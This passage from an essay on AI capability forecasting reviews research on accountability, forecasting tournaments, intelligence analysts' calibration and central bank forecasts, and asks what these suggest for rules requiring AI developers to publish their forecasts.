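The comparison with later forecasts is imperfect because participants in the 1989 experiment received no new evidence after giving their opinions, whereas a developer would have a year's worth. An experiment by Fox and Staw (1979), which Tetlock and colleagues describe, comes closer. Its participants decided whether to put more resources into a failing policy, and were most likely to do so when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. An executive whose forecast has just failed in public could be in a similar position.

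It also matters when people learn that they will have to explain themselves. Tetlock and Kim (1987) had participants predict how other people had answered a personality test and rate their confidence in each prediction. Those who expected to justify their predictions made more accurate ones and had more realistic confidence, according to Tetlock and Boettger (1989) in *Accountability*. But people who found out only after seeing the evidence did no better than people who never had to explain anything, as Ruscio (2000) notes in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*. Tetlock had found the same in 1983 with evidence from a legal case, where accountability stopped people from giving too much weight to whatever they read first.

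Accountability therefore seems to work mainly by changing how people take in evidence, and less by making them careful when they write up their conclusions. A developer that asked its testing staff for a forecast a week before the filing date would get little of this benefit. The staff would need to know, while designing and running the tests, that they would later have to say what the results implied about the next model.

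Accountability may also reduce anchoring, at least among people with no stake in the earlier number. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They theorized that people "freeze" on a first impression, an ethnic stereotype or a starting number when they stop noticing alternatives. They predicted that time pressure would increase freezing and that fear of evaluation would reduce it, and their results supported both predictions. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* reports three later experiments that confirmed the pattern for first impressions but did not test it for numbers.

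When a developer revises last year's forecast, fear of making another mistake might make it rely less on the old number, while the wish to look consistent would make it rely more. Kruglanski and Freund did not test the two motives against each other. The 1989 results suggest that the wish to look consistent could well be stronger, and an annual deadline would add time pressure. Central banks revise published forecasts under similar conditions, so their records, discussed later, are a more realistic test.

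### Accuracy and confidence

Several later experimenters did not find the gain in accuracy that Tetlock and Kim reported. Ruscio asked 112 undergraduates to predict how antisocial each of 100 men was, using scores from a standard psychological test. For each man, the students gave a best guess and a range they were 75% sure contained the true score. Half the students expected to defend their method to their peers in a recorded discussion, which did take place.

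Accountability had no effect on accuracy. The typical student's predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with the true scores, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. A simple formula that weighted every clue equally achieved 0.48. Accountable students chose more appropriate ranges, but only when Ruscio gave them strong clues with no weak ones mixed in.

The students' ranges were also far too narrow. The typical student's ranges contained the true score 38% of the time instead of 75%, and even the best student's did so only 62% of the time, so everyone in both groups was overconfident. Under METR's template, developers give similar ranges, and the true date should fall between a forecaster's 10th and 90th percentiles 80% of the time. If developers resemble Ruscio's students, their ranges will be much too narrow, and accountability will correct only part of the error. Developers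 also usually have a mix of strong clues, such as test results and trends in computing power, and weak ones, such as rumours about competitors and staff hunches.

*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) describes a similar result from two experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996). Process accountability did not make people more accurate in either experiment, but it improved their calibration in one and their discrimination in the other. Both improvements would be useful to a developer, but neither was found in both experiments.

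Hoffmann and colleagues' own experiments are less encouraging still. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length and the number of spots on their backs. They made 250 practice judgments and were told the right answer after each. One group also had to justify 20 of these judgments, chosen at random, so that another person could reproduce them, and could win a voucher for good justifications. In the first experiment, with 144 people, the features interacted to determine how poisonous a bug was. In the second, with 110 people, their effects were added together.

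Justification did not help in either case. On new bugs, people who had justified their judgments misjudged toxicity by an average of 6.2 points on a 50-point scale in the first experiment, compared with 5.5 for the control group. In the second, the averages were 6.2 and 5.8. These gaps were too small to show that justification did harm, but the second experiment's results on new bugs were about eleven times as likely if justification did not help as if it did. The only clear effect was that people felt slightly less confident just after writing a justification.

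The quality of people's reasons did not predict their accuracy either. This raises a concern about the European Code, which requires a justification for each forecast but no score. A regulator may infer from a well-argued forecast that the forecaster is accurate, which would have been a mistake in these experiments.

There are reasons not to make too much of this. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that 20 justifications may have been too few to change anyone's method, and that an unseen reader exerts less pressure than an interviewer. They also paid everyone for accuracy, so even the control group had a reason to try hard. Participants learned the answer after every practice judgment, which may have left little for accountability to add, whereas a developer might wait years to learn whether one forecast was right.

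Still, judging by the experiments, accountability seems more likely to make people less confident than to improve their best guesses, which is a more limited benefit than Tetlock and Kim's result might suggest. Lower confidence is an improvement for people who are overconfident, as most of Ruscio's students were. Wider ranges of dates would encourage a developer to start work on safeguards earlier, which is useful even if the middle of the range is no more accurate.

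### Judging the method or the result

In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) asked participants to make judgments from several clues. People who expected to be assessed on their method did better than people who expected to be assessed on their results, but only in simple tasks, where each clue contributed separately to the answer. Being assessed on method gave no advantage in more complex tasks, where the clues had to be considered together. These findings qualify the conclusion of many psychologists that assessing people on their method works better than assessing them on their results.

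Capability forecasting probably belongs with the complex tasks. A model that can either find software flaws or plan a long attack, but not both, may pose little danger, while a model that can do both may be very dangerous. Forecasters who carefully estimated each skill and added up the results could miss the danger of the combination.

A legislator considering a new duty also needs to know how process accountability compares with no accountability at all. When Hoffmann and colleagues made that comparison, they found no benefit. They suggest that in earlier studies outcome accountability may have made people worse, so that process accountability looked good beside it. If they are right, judging developers on whether their forecasts came true could do harm, at least where they have no chance to learn from the verdict. (Forecasting tournaments do offer that chance, and come next.)

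The case for process accountability has also rested on research into escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more money into a project because one has already spent a lot on it. This resembles clinging to a failing forecast. *Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of getting people to respond to bad news about a losing project. Among the most effective were judging people on their decision process, making failure less threatening, and setting in advance a minimum result below which the policy would change.

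The finding on process accountability has not held up well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replication attempts, lists a two-study replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) as a failure. The first study kept the materials and procedure as close to the original as possible and did not reproduce the effects, and the second made participants feel more strongly accountable. One failed replication does not prove that the effect is absent, but nobody should count on a written justification to stop a developer from defending an outdated date.

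The failure is not evidence against the other two remedies, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did not test. Both would be easy to adapt. Along with its forecast, a developer could write down which test results would make it change the date. Its managers could make clear that nobody will lose their job for an honest forecast that turns out wrong.

### When more thought makes a forecast worse

People who expect to justify a judgment tend to use more of the information they have, which can make their judgments worse if some of it is irrelevant. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict a student's grades. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, which was either 3 or 31. Others also learned things that most people in an earlier test had rated as useless for predicting grades, such as that he was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. The average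 grade was 3.0 out of 4, and the researchers measured how far each prediction was from it.

When anonymous participants knew only Robert's study hours, their predictions differed from the average by 0.575 points. Adding useless details reduced that difference by nearly half, to 0.315. Among accountable participants, the details reduced it by more than four-fifths, from 0.62 to 0.11, because these participants looked for meaning in everything. One took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and another thought he was emotionally unstable because he had never dated anyone for more than two months.

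The same thing happened when participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. The useless details weakened anonymous participants' predictions by 38% and accountable participants' predictions by 82%. Each of these groups had only twenty people, but the pattern was similar in both tasks.

When Tetlock and Boettger added relevant facts that pointed the same way as the study hours, accountable students made more extreme predictions than anonymous ones, 0.78 points from the average compared with 0.67. They were willing to commit themselves when the evidence supported it, rather than simply retreating to a safe middle position as sceptics might expect. However, they did not risk being sued if they were wrong about Robert.

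Suppose a developer's test results on cyberattacks, taken alone, support a 70% chance of reaching the next tier within a year. Its forecasters know that readers will examine their reasoning, so they add a staff survey, some remarks by a competitor and a history of past delays, none of which bears much on the question, and end up at 55%. The forecast would be worse, even though the document would look more thorough and the number more prudent.

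Ruscio gives some grounds for thinking that developers could avoid this. Accountable students in that experiment gave the weak clues no more weight than other students did, probably because Ruscio had told everyone which clues were weak. Students who moderated their predictions somewhat were also more accurate than those who moderated them very little or a great deal, because people's unaided predictions tend to be too extreme. So the danger is greatest when forecasters do not know which evidence matters, and little is known about which evidence matters for capability forecasts. To find out, a developer would have to check which of its early tests had predicted what later models could do, and it has only a few generations of models to check.

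### From students to companies

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the early experiments in 1999, and later researchers still rely on their review. Their conditions for careful, self-critical thought are largely the ones in Beck's article, but they add that the audience should care more about how people reason than about any particular answer. Lerner (2003) built these findings into a broader framework that also covers cases where accountability has no effect or makes matters worse.

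Readers of a capability forecast differ in how well they meet two of the conditions, being well informed and having a legitimate reason to ask. The AI Office employs specialists, and developers that signed the Code have accepted its right to ask. Journalists and investors vary much more in what they know, and some developers will think them hostile. On these two conditions, a private filing does at least as well as publication. Publication does better only if it reaches well-informed critics outside the regulator, such as academic security researchers.

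Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, reviewed 57 studies of accountability in organisations published since 1998 and found mixed results. They warn that more accountability may not steadily increase its effects, and cite earlier work suggesting that both too little and too much can do harm. They also treat accountability as a state of mind. Two people under the same rule may feel very different pressure, and the employee who makes a forecast may not feel a duty that falls on the company.

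Together with the null results of 2017 and 2021, this suggests that the conditions Lerner and Tetlock list make improvement possible but do not guarantee it. The condition about judging people on their reasoning now looks weakest. The findings on timing and on known audiences have better support in these experiments, though much of that support comes from Tetlock and a few collaborators.

This research relies less on students than critics sometimes suggest. Aleksovska and colleagues found 266 experiments in 211 studies published up to 2016, including work on auditors judging fraud, police handling riots and managers reluctant to abandon a failing project. In *Encouraging Decision Vigilance Through Increased Accountability*, Fandt gave 140 customer service representatives a realistic exercise from their own job, but measured how vigilantly they decided, not whether they decided well.

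Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999), an experiment with advertising professionals, is the one most like a forecasting meeting at a developer. Brown asked account managers, researchers and creative staff from several agencies for their private opinions of twelve advertisements, then gave them market research and asked them to predict how much consumers would like each one. Account managers and researchers who had to explain themselves relied on the market research more than colleagues who did not, while creative staff who had to explain themselves relied on it less. Each group moved towards the style of judgment that its own department respected, and Brown concluded that accountability can make it harder for a mixed group to agree.

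Accountability also made these professionals more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas it had made Tetlock and Boettger's students less confident. One possible explanation is that professionals can fall back on a method their colleagues already approve of, and feel safer for having used it. If so, accountability at a company might not bring the healthy loss of confidence that was its most useful effect on the students. A developer's safety testers might become more confident because they put more trust in their test results, and its product managers because they put more trust in their intuition about what customers can do with a model.

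Some of Brown's results were encouraging. When the market research was a poor guide, accountable staff gave more weight to their own judgment, so they had evidently read the research closely enough to notice its weakness.

Even so, all these experiments differ from a publication requirement in ways that could matter. Chang and colleagues observe in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* that most earlier work took place in single sessions, gave participants little chance to learn, and used questions whose answers the experimenters already knew. Nobody knows the answer to a capability forecast when the developer makes it, and the developer has months to work on it. The extra time could allow much deeper analysis than a student manages in an hour, but it could equally allow more thorough bolstering by people with far more to lose.

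Most of the experiments also tested individuals who saw the evidence, made the judgment and expected to explain it themselves. A company divides these jobs. Engineers run the tests, a forecasting team may turn the results into a date, lawyers edit the text, and an executive signs it. The executive will feel most of the pressure from a published forecast, but may see only a late draft. In the experiments on timing, accountability did not help people who learned of it after they had seen the evidence. The engineers know the evidence best, but they may not expect to answer for the forecast at all.

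## What happens when forecasters are scored again and again

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament that had many features laboratory studies of accountability lack. Volunteers estimated the chances of real events, revised their estimates as often as they liked over weeks or months, and later found out whether they had been right. Five university teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its own forecasters, and in the last year it tested the effects of accountability.

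### Scoring the result or the reasoning

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes that experiment. Chang, Atanasov, Patil, Mellers and Tetlock followed 1,850 people from August 2014 to June 2015. The 137 questions included whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by January and whether an EU country would report a case of Ebola by June. Everyone first took an online course in forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three forms of accountability, and to work either alone or in a team.

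The researchers told the outcome group that only accuracy mattered. Members received a Brier score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month, and could see how they ranked. The process group was told that accuracy would not count, and its members received a monthly score out of 100 for how they worked. Half of that score reflected habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from ratings of their written justifications, each rated by about eleven trained forecasters from outside the experiment. A hybrid group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

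The researchers averaged each group's forecasts every day and scored the average. They used the original Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The gap between the outcome and process groups was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. The gap was even less clear for individuals. Process group members scored 0.018 worse on average than outcome group members, and a second measure of accuracy showed no reliable difference. Individuals in the hybrid group did as well as those in the outcome group.

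Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help at first, because good guidelines spare beginners some obvious mistakes, and to hold people back later. In fact, individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, and the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. Its lead also grew by about 0.04 between each question's opening and closing, so people judged on their results seem to have become better at adjusting to news.

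These results differ from those of the laboratory studies that favoured judging people on their method. The researchers think the task explains the difference, because world events change and people who must show good method may keep using approved practices for too long. In all three groups, people who reported using the course's principles more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate, perhaps because rewarding the habits of good forecasters encouraged those habits more than the thinking behind them.

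All three groups learned how their questions had turned out, so this alone was not enough to close the gap. But the outcome group also received more frequent and more relevant scores than the process group, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from being judged on accuracy and how much from seeing one's accuracy measured three times a month.

A further comparison suggests that judging people on results also works better than not judging them at all. Forecasters who received no scores or feedback did worse than a comparison group that answered for its results, averaging 0.411 against 0.282, a difference of about half a standard deviation. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers ran the comparison on a separate platform and warn that the groups were not well matched. The group without accountability also had no training, but that probably does not explain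 the gap, since untrained forecasters who answered for their results scored 0.269, slightly better than the trained outcome group.

The process group's one advantage was that its members wrote more persuasive justifications. Other forecasters changed their own estimates 10.6% of the time after reading one from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. These changes were in the right direction 85% of the time, and readers gained about as much accuracy whichever group had written the justification. A regulator could therefore learn something from a developer's reasoning even if writing it down had not improved the developer's own forecast. The hybrid group came close to the best group on both accuracy and persuasion, so combining the two approaches looks attractive where accuracy can be scored.

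### Training, teamwork and practice

In its earlier years, the Good Judgment Project tested other ways to improve forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when forecasters answered 199 questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days. Some forecasters received about 45 minutes of training in probability, and some worked in teams that shared news and criticised one another's reasoning. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams. The scores below are from the second year, use the same scale from 0 to 2, and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

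| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork helped more than training, especially near the end of a question, when members had gathered information to share. Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week. Some of that lead reflects talent, because the researchers had picked superforecasters for their earlier scores. But superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

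Training and teamwork helped even when Mellers and colleagues compared people's scores on the same question. They made this comparison because forecasters could choose which questions to answer, so the better groups might have picked easier ones.

Most forecasters were slightly overconfident, though training reduced their overconfidence. They were most overconfident when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. The researchers attribute this to forecasters not updating their forecasts. A capability forecast that a developer reviewed only once a year could become outdated in much the same way.

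*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the training experiments. Training of under an hour improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 12% each year. The principle most closely linked to accuracy was using comparison classes, which means asking how often similar things have happened before. A developer could ask how many of its past models reached a higher risk tier within a year of the one before, although it would have only a few cases.

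The effect of feedback alone is harder to establish, because everyone in the training experiments could see their scores. Mellers and colleagues suggest that clear feedback helps explain why their forecasters were well calibrated, as weather forecasters and expert bridge players are. But Chang and colleagues found that forecasters who returned after a year of being scored were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. In the third year, untrained veterans averaged 0.36 and untrained newcomers 0.33. People chose whether to return, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that developers would improve merely by being scored. Accuracy was associated with returning to the same question and revising the forecast.

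### Canadian analysts and underconfidence

Volunteers in a tournament risk little more than a low place on a leaderboard. Intelligence analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and senior officials, so their record is a better test of whether scrutiny makes professionals too cautious. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a probability on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division determined what had happened.

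The analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074 on the 0-to-1 scale. Their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Tetlock.

Their main fault was underconfidence, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50%. Events they considered likely, for example, happened even more often than they had predicted. They were typically underconfident by about 11 percentage points on harder questions and 4 on easier ones, and by 7 points on questions that mattered more to policymakers, compared with 4 on those that mattered less.

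Mandel and Barnes think accountability is the likely cause. The analysts answered to several sceptical audiences and knew how serious the consequences of a mistake on an important question could be, so they avoided overstating what they knew. Few of their forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, where many would have been if the analysts had merely wanted to be safe. On this account, scrutiny made the forecasts more cautious but left them useful.

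The forecasters may instead have been underconfident because the questions were easy, which tends to make people underconfident whether or not anyone holds them to account. In *Judging political judgment* (2014), Tetlock and Mellers point out that 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year and that over half earned a nearly perfect score. Mandel and Barnes reply that underconfidence was greater on the harder questions, the reverse of the usual pattern. This is a good reply, but their experts rated difficulty after the events, when it is hard to forget how things turned out. Tetlock and Mellers also ask what the "harder" questions were being compared with.

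Later evidence does not settle what causes the underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence in a larger set of Canadian forecasts. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* cites research in which intelligence analysts were also underconfident in experimental tasks. If analysts are cautious even when no minister will read their answers, professional habit may matter as much as immediate pressure.

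Other officials are overconfident. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that when these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time, so working in national security evidently does not by itself make people cautious. These officials were answering a survey, while the Canadians were writing reports they would have to defend. That difference fits the view that accountability restrains confidence, but the two groups also differed in their jobs, their expertise and the questions they faced.

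Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct if it is consistent. Mandel and Barnes replaced each stated probability *f* with

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ),

where *a* controls how far the forecasts move away from 50%. The best value was 2.2, which turns 75% into 92% and 25% into 8% but leaves 50% alone. This reduced the typical gap between the probabilities and how often events happened from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Rounding the results to the analysts' own scale gave 4.6 points, so the office could have used the method in practice.

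These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the value of *a* using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement. They also warn other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own records. It would make an overconfident agency's forecasts worse. Policymakers who had already learned to read "75%" as "nearly certain" would also need to know about the change, or they would correct the number twice.

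Mild underconfidence would be tolerable for a developer. A forecast of 75% that ought to be 92% should still prompt work on safeguards, and one of 25% that ought to be 8% would lead to some unnecessary preparation. But readers could not safely correct the numbers themselves, because a developer might publish only four forecasts a year, whereas Mandel and Barnes estimated the bias from over 1,500.

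### Swinging between misses and false alarms

The Canadian analysts leaned consistently towards caution. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe a less stable pattern in US intelligence agencies that they call accountability ping-pong. Critics blamed the agencies for failing to foresee the 11 September 2001 attacks, and then for wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency that has just missed a threat becomes quicker to raise the alarm. After enough false alarms, it gets a reputation for crying wolf, so it demands more evidence before issuing a warning and eventually misses another threat.

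These swings change the mix of errors without adding skill, which critics can easily overlook. Suppose an agency warns of six out of ten coups that happen and raises false alarms in two out of ten cases where no coup happens. After criticism, it warns of eight coups and raises four false alarms. A more skilled agency would catch eight while still raising only two false alarms, but a critic who looks only at missed coups could not tell these two outcomes apart.

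Blame also encourages vagueness. Tetlock and Mellers argue that an agency facing unpredictable criticism has good reason to make its estimates as "qualification-laden, open-ended, and nonfalsifiable as it can get away with". They invent a typical forecast that North Korea will probably continue its threats, but that a change of leader raises the possibility of sharp shifts in either direction. The agency could later claim to have foreseen almost anything. A developer could protect itself in the same way by predicting "significant cyber capabilities" in "the coming period".

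The two psychologists base this account on theory and recent history, and they call their own curves of agency performance speculative. Better evidence would be hard to get. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and so do not know which way they are biased. In their chapter for the National Academies, Tetlock and Mellers reproduce eight official standards for American analysts. Seven concern matters such as sourcing, logic and consistency. Only the last requires accurate judgments, and it includes the caveat that accuracy can be hard to establish.

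Tetlock and Mellers recommend regular scoring as a way out of the cycle. An agency with a long record can answer an angry legislator with evidence about its overall performance, and can test whether its training works. But the Brier score penalizes a missed attack and a false alarm equally, although the public doesn't consider them equally bad. Scores could give misses more weight, but someone would then have to say how many false alarms to tolerate to avoid one miss, and politicians may be reluctant to give a number. The same question would arise for a developer's forecasts of biological weapons capability, and companies and regulators might well answer it differently.

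Tetlock and Mellers also observe that people tend to demand outcome accountability from organisations they distrust. For example, critics of big business want hiring statistics, and critics of state schools want test results. A developer may therefore take a demand for scores as an accusation, even if the regulator only wants to find out which methods work.

### With only a few forecasts a year

The benefits of outcome accountability in the tournament grew with repetition. A forecaster who received three scores a month would have had about thirty by the end of the season. A developer that made four forecasts a year would need more than seven years to get that many, even if every forecast resolved promptly, and by then its models and staff would have changed. Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results would hold with fewer chances to learn. But they think the findings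 are most relevant to forecasts one or two years ahead, a plausible time frame for the next risk tier.

The tournament's organisers also wrote questions that outsiders could settle, which is difficult even for people who are trying to be clear. The Canadian analysts meant their forecasts to be as specific as possible, yet about 20% of those with numbers had ambiguous outcomes. A developer that judges its own tiers can choose how to read an unclear result, and it will then learn less from its score.

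The volunteers also had no influence over whether Russia annexed more territory. Mandel and Barnes contrast intelligence analysts, who do not make policy, with doctors and lawyers, whose clients care more about the result than the prediction. A doctor who wrongly expected a patient to die will hear few complaints if the patient recovers. A developer is more like the doctor because it partly controls what it predicts, so a good score may only show that it stuck to its plans.

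There is less evidence on the effects of publishing forecasts than on the effects of scoring them. Tournament forecasters competed with other volunteers, and no company's share price depended on their answers. The Canadian government left the analysts' numbers out of the finished reports. The good results came from people whose forecasts were scored or who answered to informed superiors. Private filings could create the same accountability at least as well as public forecasts.

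Training, teamwork and frequent revision are the easiest practices to transfer, because a company can adopt them without waiting years for results. Adopting them doesn't require publishing anything either, so a publication requirement would help here only if it pushed developers to adopt practices they had been neglecting. The European Code requires periodic reviews but otherwise mandates none of the three. It puts developers in much the same position as the tournament's process group, but without the monthly feedback.

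## What central banks' published forecasts show

For decades, central banks have published forecasts of things they partly control. The Bank of England forecasts inflation and sets interest rates to influence it. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, also forecasts the interest rate it sets. Investors trade on these forecasts within seconds, and politicians quote them when they turn out wrong. Central bankers therefore face pressures much closer to an AI developer's than volunteers in forecasting tournaments do.

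It is hard to judge the effect of publication from their record, though, because central banks usually changed something else at about the same time as they started publishing forecasts. The Bank of England introduced its best-known forecast charts in 1996, four years after the UK adopted an inflation target and a year before the government let the Bank set interest rates. Comparing its forecasts before and after 1996 therefore cannot show whether publication caused any difference.

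Economic forecasts are also much easier to check than forecasts about capability thresholds. A statistics office announces the inflation rate on a known day, and everyone knows the central bank's interest rate exactly. Some figures are revised later. By October 2026, the estimate of US growth in the first half of the year had risen from 1.8% to 2.4%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). That revision corrected a number whose definition everyone accepts, whereas people who disagree about whether a model can break into "many hardened" systems may not agree on what would settle the question.

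### The Bank of England's probability charts

The Bank of England's charts show inflation as a fan of shaded bands that widens into the future. Together the bands cover 90% of the outcomes the Bank considers possible, with the most likely ones in the darkest band. To draw a fan chart, the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee must decide on the most likely inflation rate in each quarter, how uncertain that rate is, and whether the risks lie mainly above or below it. The European Code requires less of developers, who may submit a range of dates without a probability.

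The Bank's calibration has varied over time. *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (Wallis, 2004) found that the early fan charts were too wide. Inflation was stable and landed near the middle of the fan more often than the Bank's probabilities implied. In November 2021, the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above the top of the fan. Forecasters who judge uncertainty largely by the size of their past mistakes tend to be underconfident in quiet periods and overconfident just before a shock.

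It is hard to conclude much more than this, even from such a long record. The Bank published over a hundred quarterly fan charts between 1996 and 2024, but most of the same unexpected events affect two-year forecasts made in neighbouring quarters. Those 28 years contain only fourteen two-year periods that do not overlap. If the 90% band were calibrated and each period were independent of the others, there would be a 16% chance of the outcome falling outside the band three or more times in fourteen, and a 23% chance of it never doing so. A developer's forecasts for its four risks would overlap in much the same way.

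After the failures of 2021 and 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), compared the Bank's errors with those of six other central banks and of outside forecasters in the UK. The Bank's accuracy had worsened sharply, but so had the others', and its record was broadly comparable with theirs. Bernanke thought unusually large errors had probably been unavoidable in the circumstances. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the recent errors.

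Critics who looked only at the Bank's errors would have concluded that it was unusually bad at forecasting. A regulator judging a developer by its forecasts would need similar forecasts from other developers, or from independent forecasters, to tell whether the developer was bad at forecasting or the year was hard to predict.

Bernanke found serious faults in how the Bank made its forecasts. Its software was out of date, and its main economic model had weaknesses that staff covered with makeshift adjustments. Staff also tended to make small changes to the previous forecast, which could slow their recognition of larger shifts in the economy. The Bank had published forecasts for a quarter of a century, and journalists and investors had examined each one, but this had not forced it to fix these faults. Outsiders could see that the forecasts were wrong, but they could not see the condition of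 the software used to make them. This counts against the expectation, held by supporters of publication, that public scrutiny would push AI developers to improve their methods.

The Bank also mistakenly treated the jump in inflation as temporary. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* attributes this to too much faith that businesses and households would go on expecting low inflation. That assumption was flattering for a central bank because it relied on the public's trust in the Bank. A developer might just as naturally assume that its safeguards will hold or that its next model will behave well.

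The Bank of England's *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024) reports that Bernanke's review made twelve recommendations. One was to drop the fan charts, which Bernanke thought had weak foundations and gave readers little information they could not get more directly. He preferred alternative scenarios, in which the Bank would describe how the economy might develop if, say, energy prices rose again, and how the Bank would respond. In its formal response, the Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review, and in May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

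Scenarios may well help policymakers think, but they are harder to score. If the Bank describes two possible futures without giving either a probability, no one can later show that it was overconfident. A developer that replaced its probabilities with scenarios would show readers more of its reasoning but make it harder for them to check its judgment against what happened.

Economists who follow the Bank disagreed about whether Bernanke's review went far enough. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, welcomed the review, saying it was diplomatic in tone but revealed "deep-seated failings", and they identified further failings. Their essay appeared in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection edited by Aikman and Barwell (2024). In the same collection, Robert Wood called the review a huge missed opportunity, and Tomasz Wieladek warned that guidance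 based on scenarios might raise the UK's borrowing costs by making investors demand higher returns for risk.

The Bank's main forecast is also hard to score because it assumes that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, which may not be the path the committee intends. If the Bank forecasts high inflation on that assumption and then raises rates above that path to prevent it, inflation may turn out low even though the forecast was sound. A capability forecast that assumes a certain amount of computing power has the same problem, so readers need to know the assumption before they score the forecast.

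### Policymakers and their staff

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, publishes a summary of its members' economic forecasts. The Fed's staff economists prepare separate forecasts for the committee, which the public sees only about five years later. Committee members can read the staff forecast before settling on their own, so they should be able to forecast at least as accurately as the staff.

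Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, tested whether the committee improved on it. They estimated how much weight each forecast deserved in predicting what happened:

*outcome* = *a* + *b* × *staff forecast* + *c* × *committee forecast* + *error*.

If committee members knew something useful that the staff did not, *c* would be above zero. For inflation and unemployment, Romer and Romer found that *c* was essentially zero and *b* essentially one. So if the staff expected inflation of 3% and the committee expected 2.5%, the best prediction would have been 3%, and a reader would have done well to ignore the committee's adjustment. The results for economic growth were less clear.

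The staff, whose forecasts were not made public immediately, therefore forecast better than the committee members. This fits the sceptics' view of publication but supports it only weakly. The staff were full-time forecasters with large models, while committee members had many other duties and might have forecast just as poorly in private.

Romer and Romer also found that gaps between the two forecasts helped predict unexpected changes in interest rates, and concluded that policymakers had acted in part on misguided information. If so, the published forecasts at least partly reflected the views the committee used to set rates. But members who already wanted higher rates may have given higher inflation forecasts to justify them, which would produce the same pattern.

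Ellison and Sargent offer a kinder explanation in *A Defense of the FOMC* (2012). They argue that committee members did not fully trust their models, so they forecast a bad case that their policy had to withstand rather than the outcome they thought most likely. If so, it would be unfair to judge their forecasts by how accurate they were compared with the staff's.

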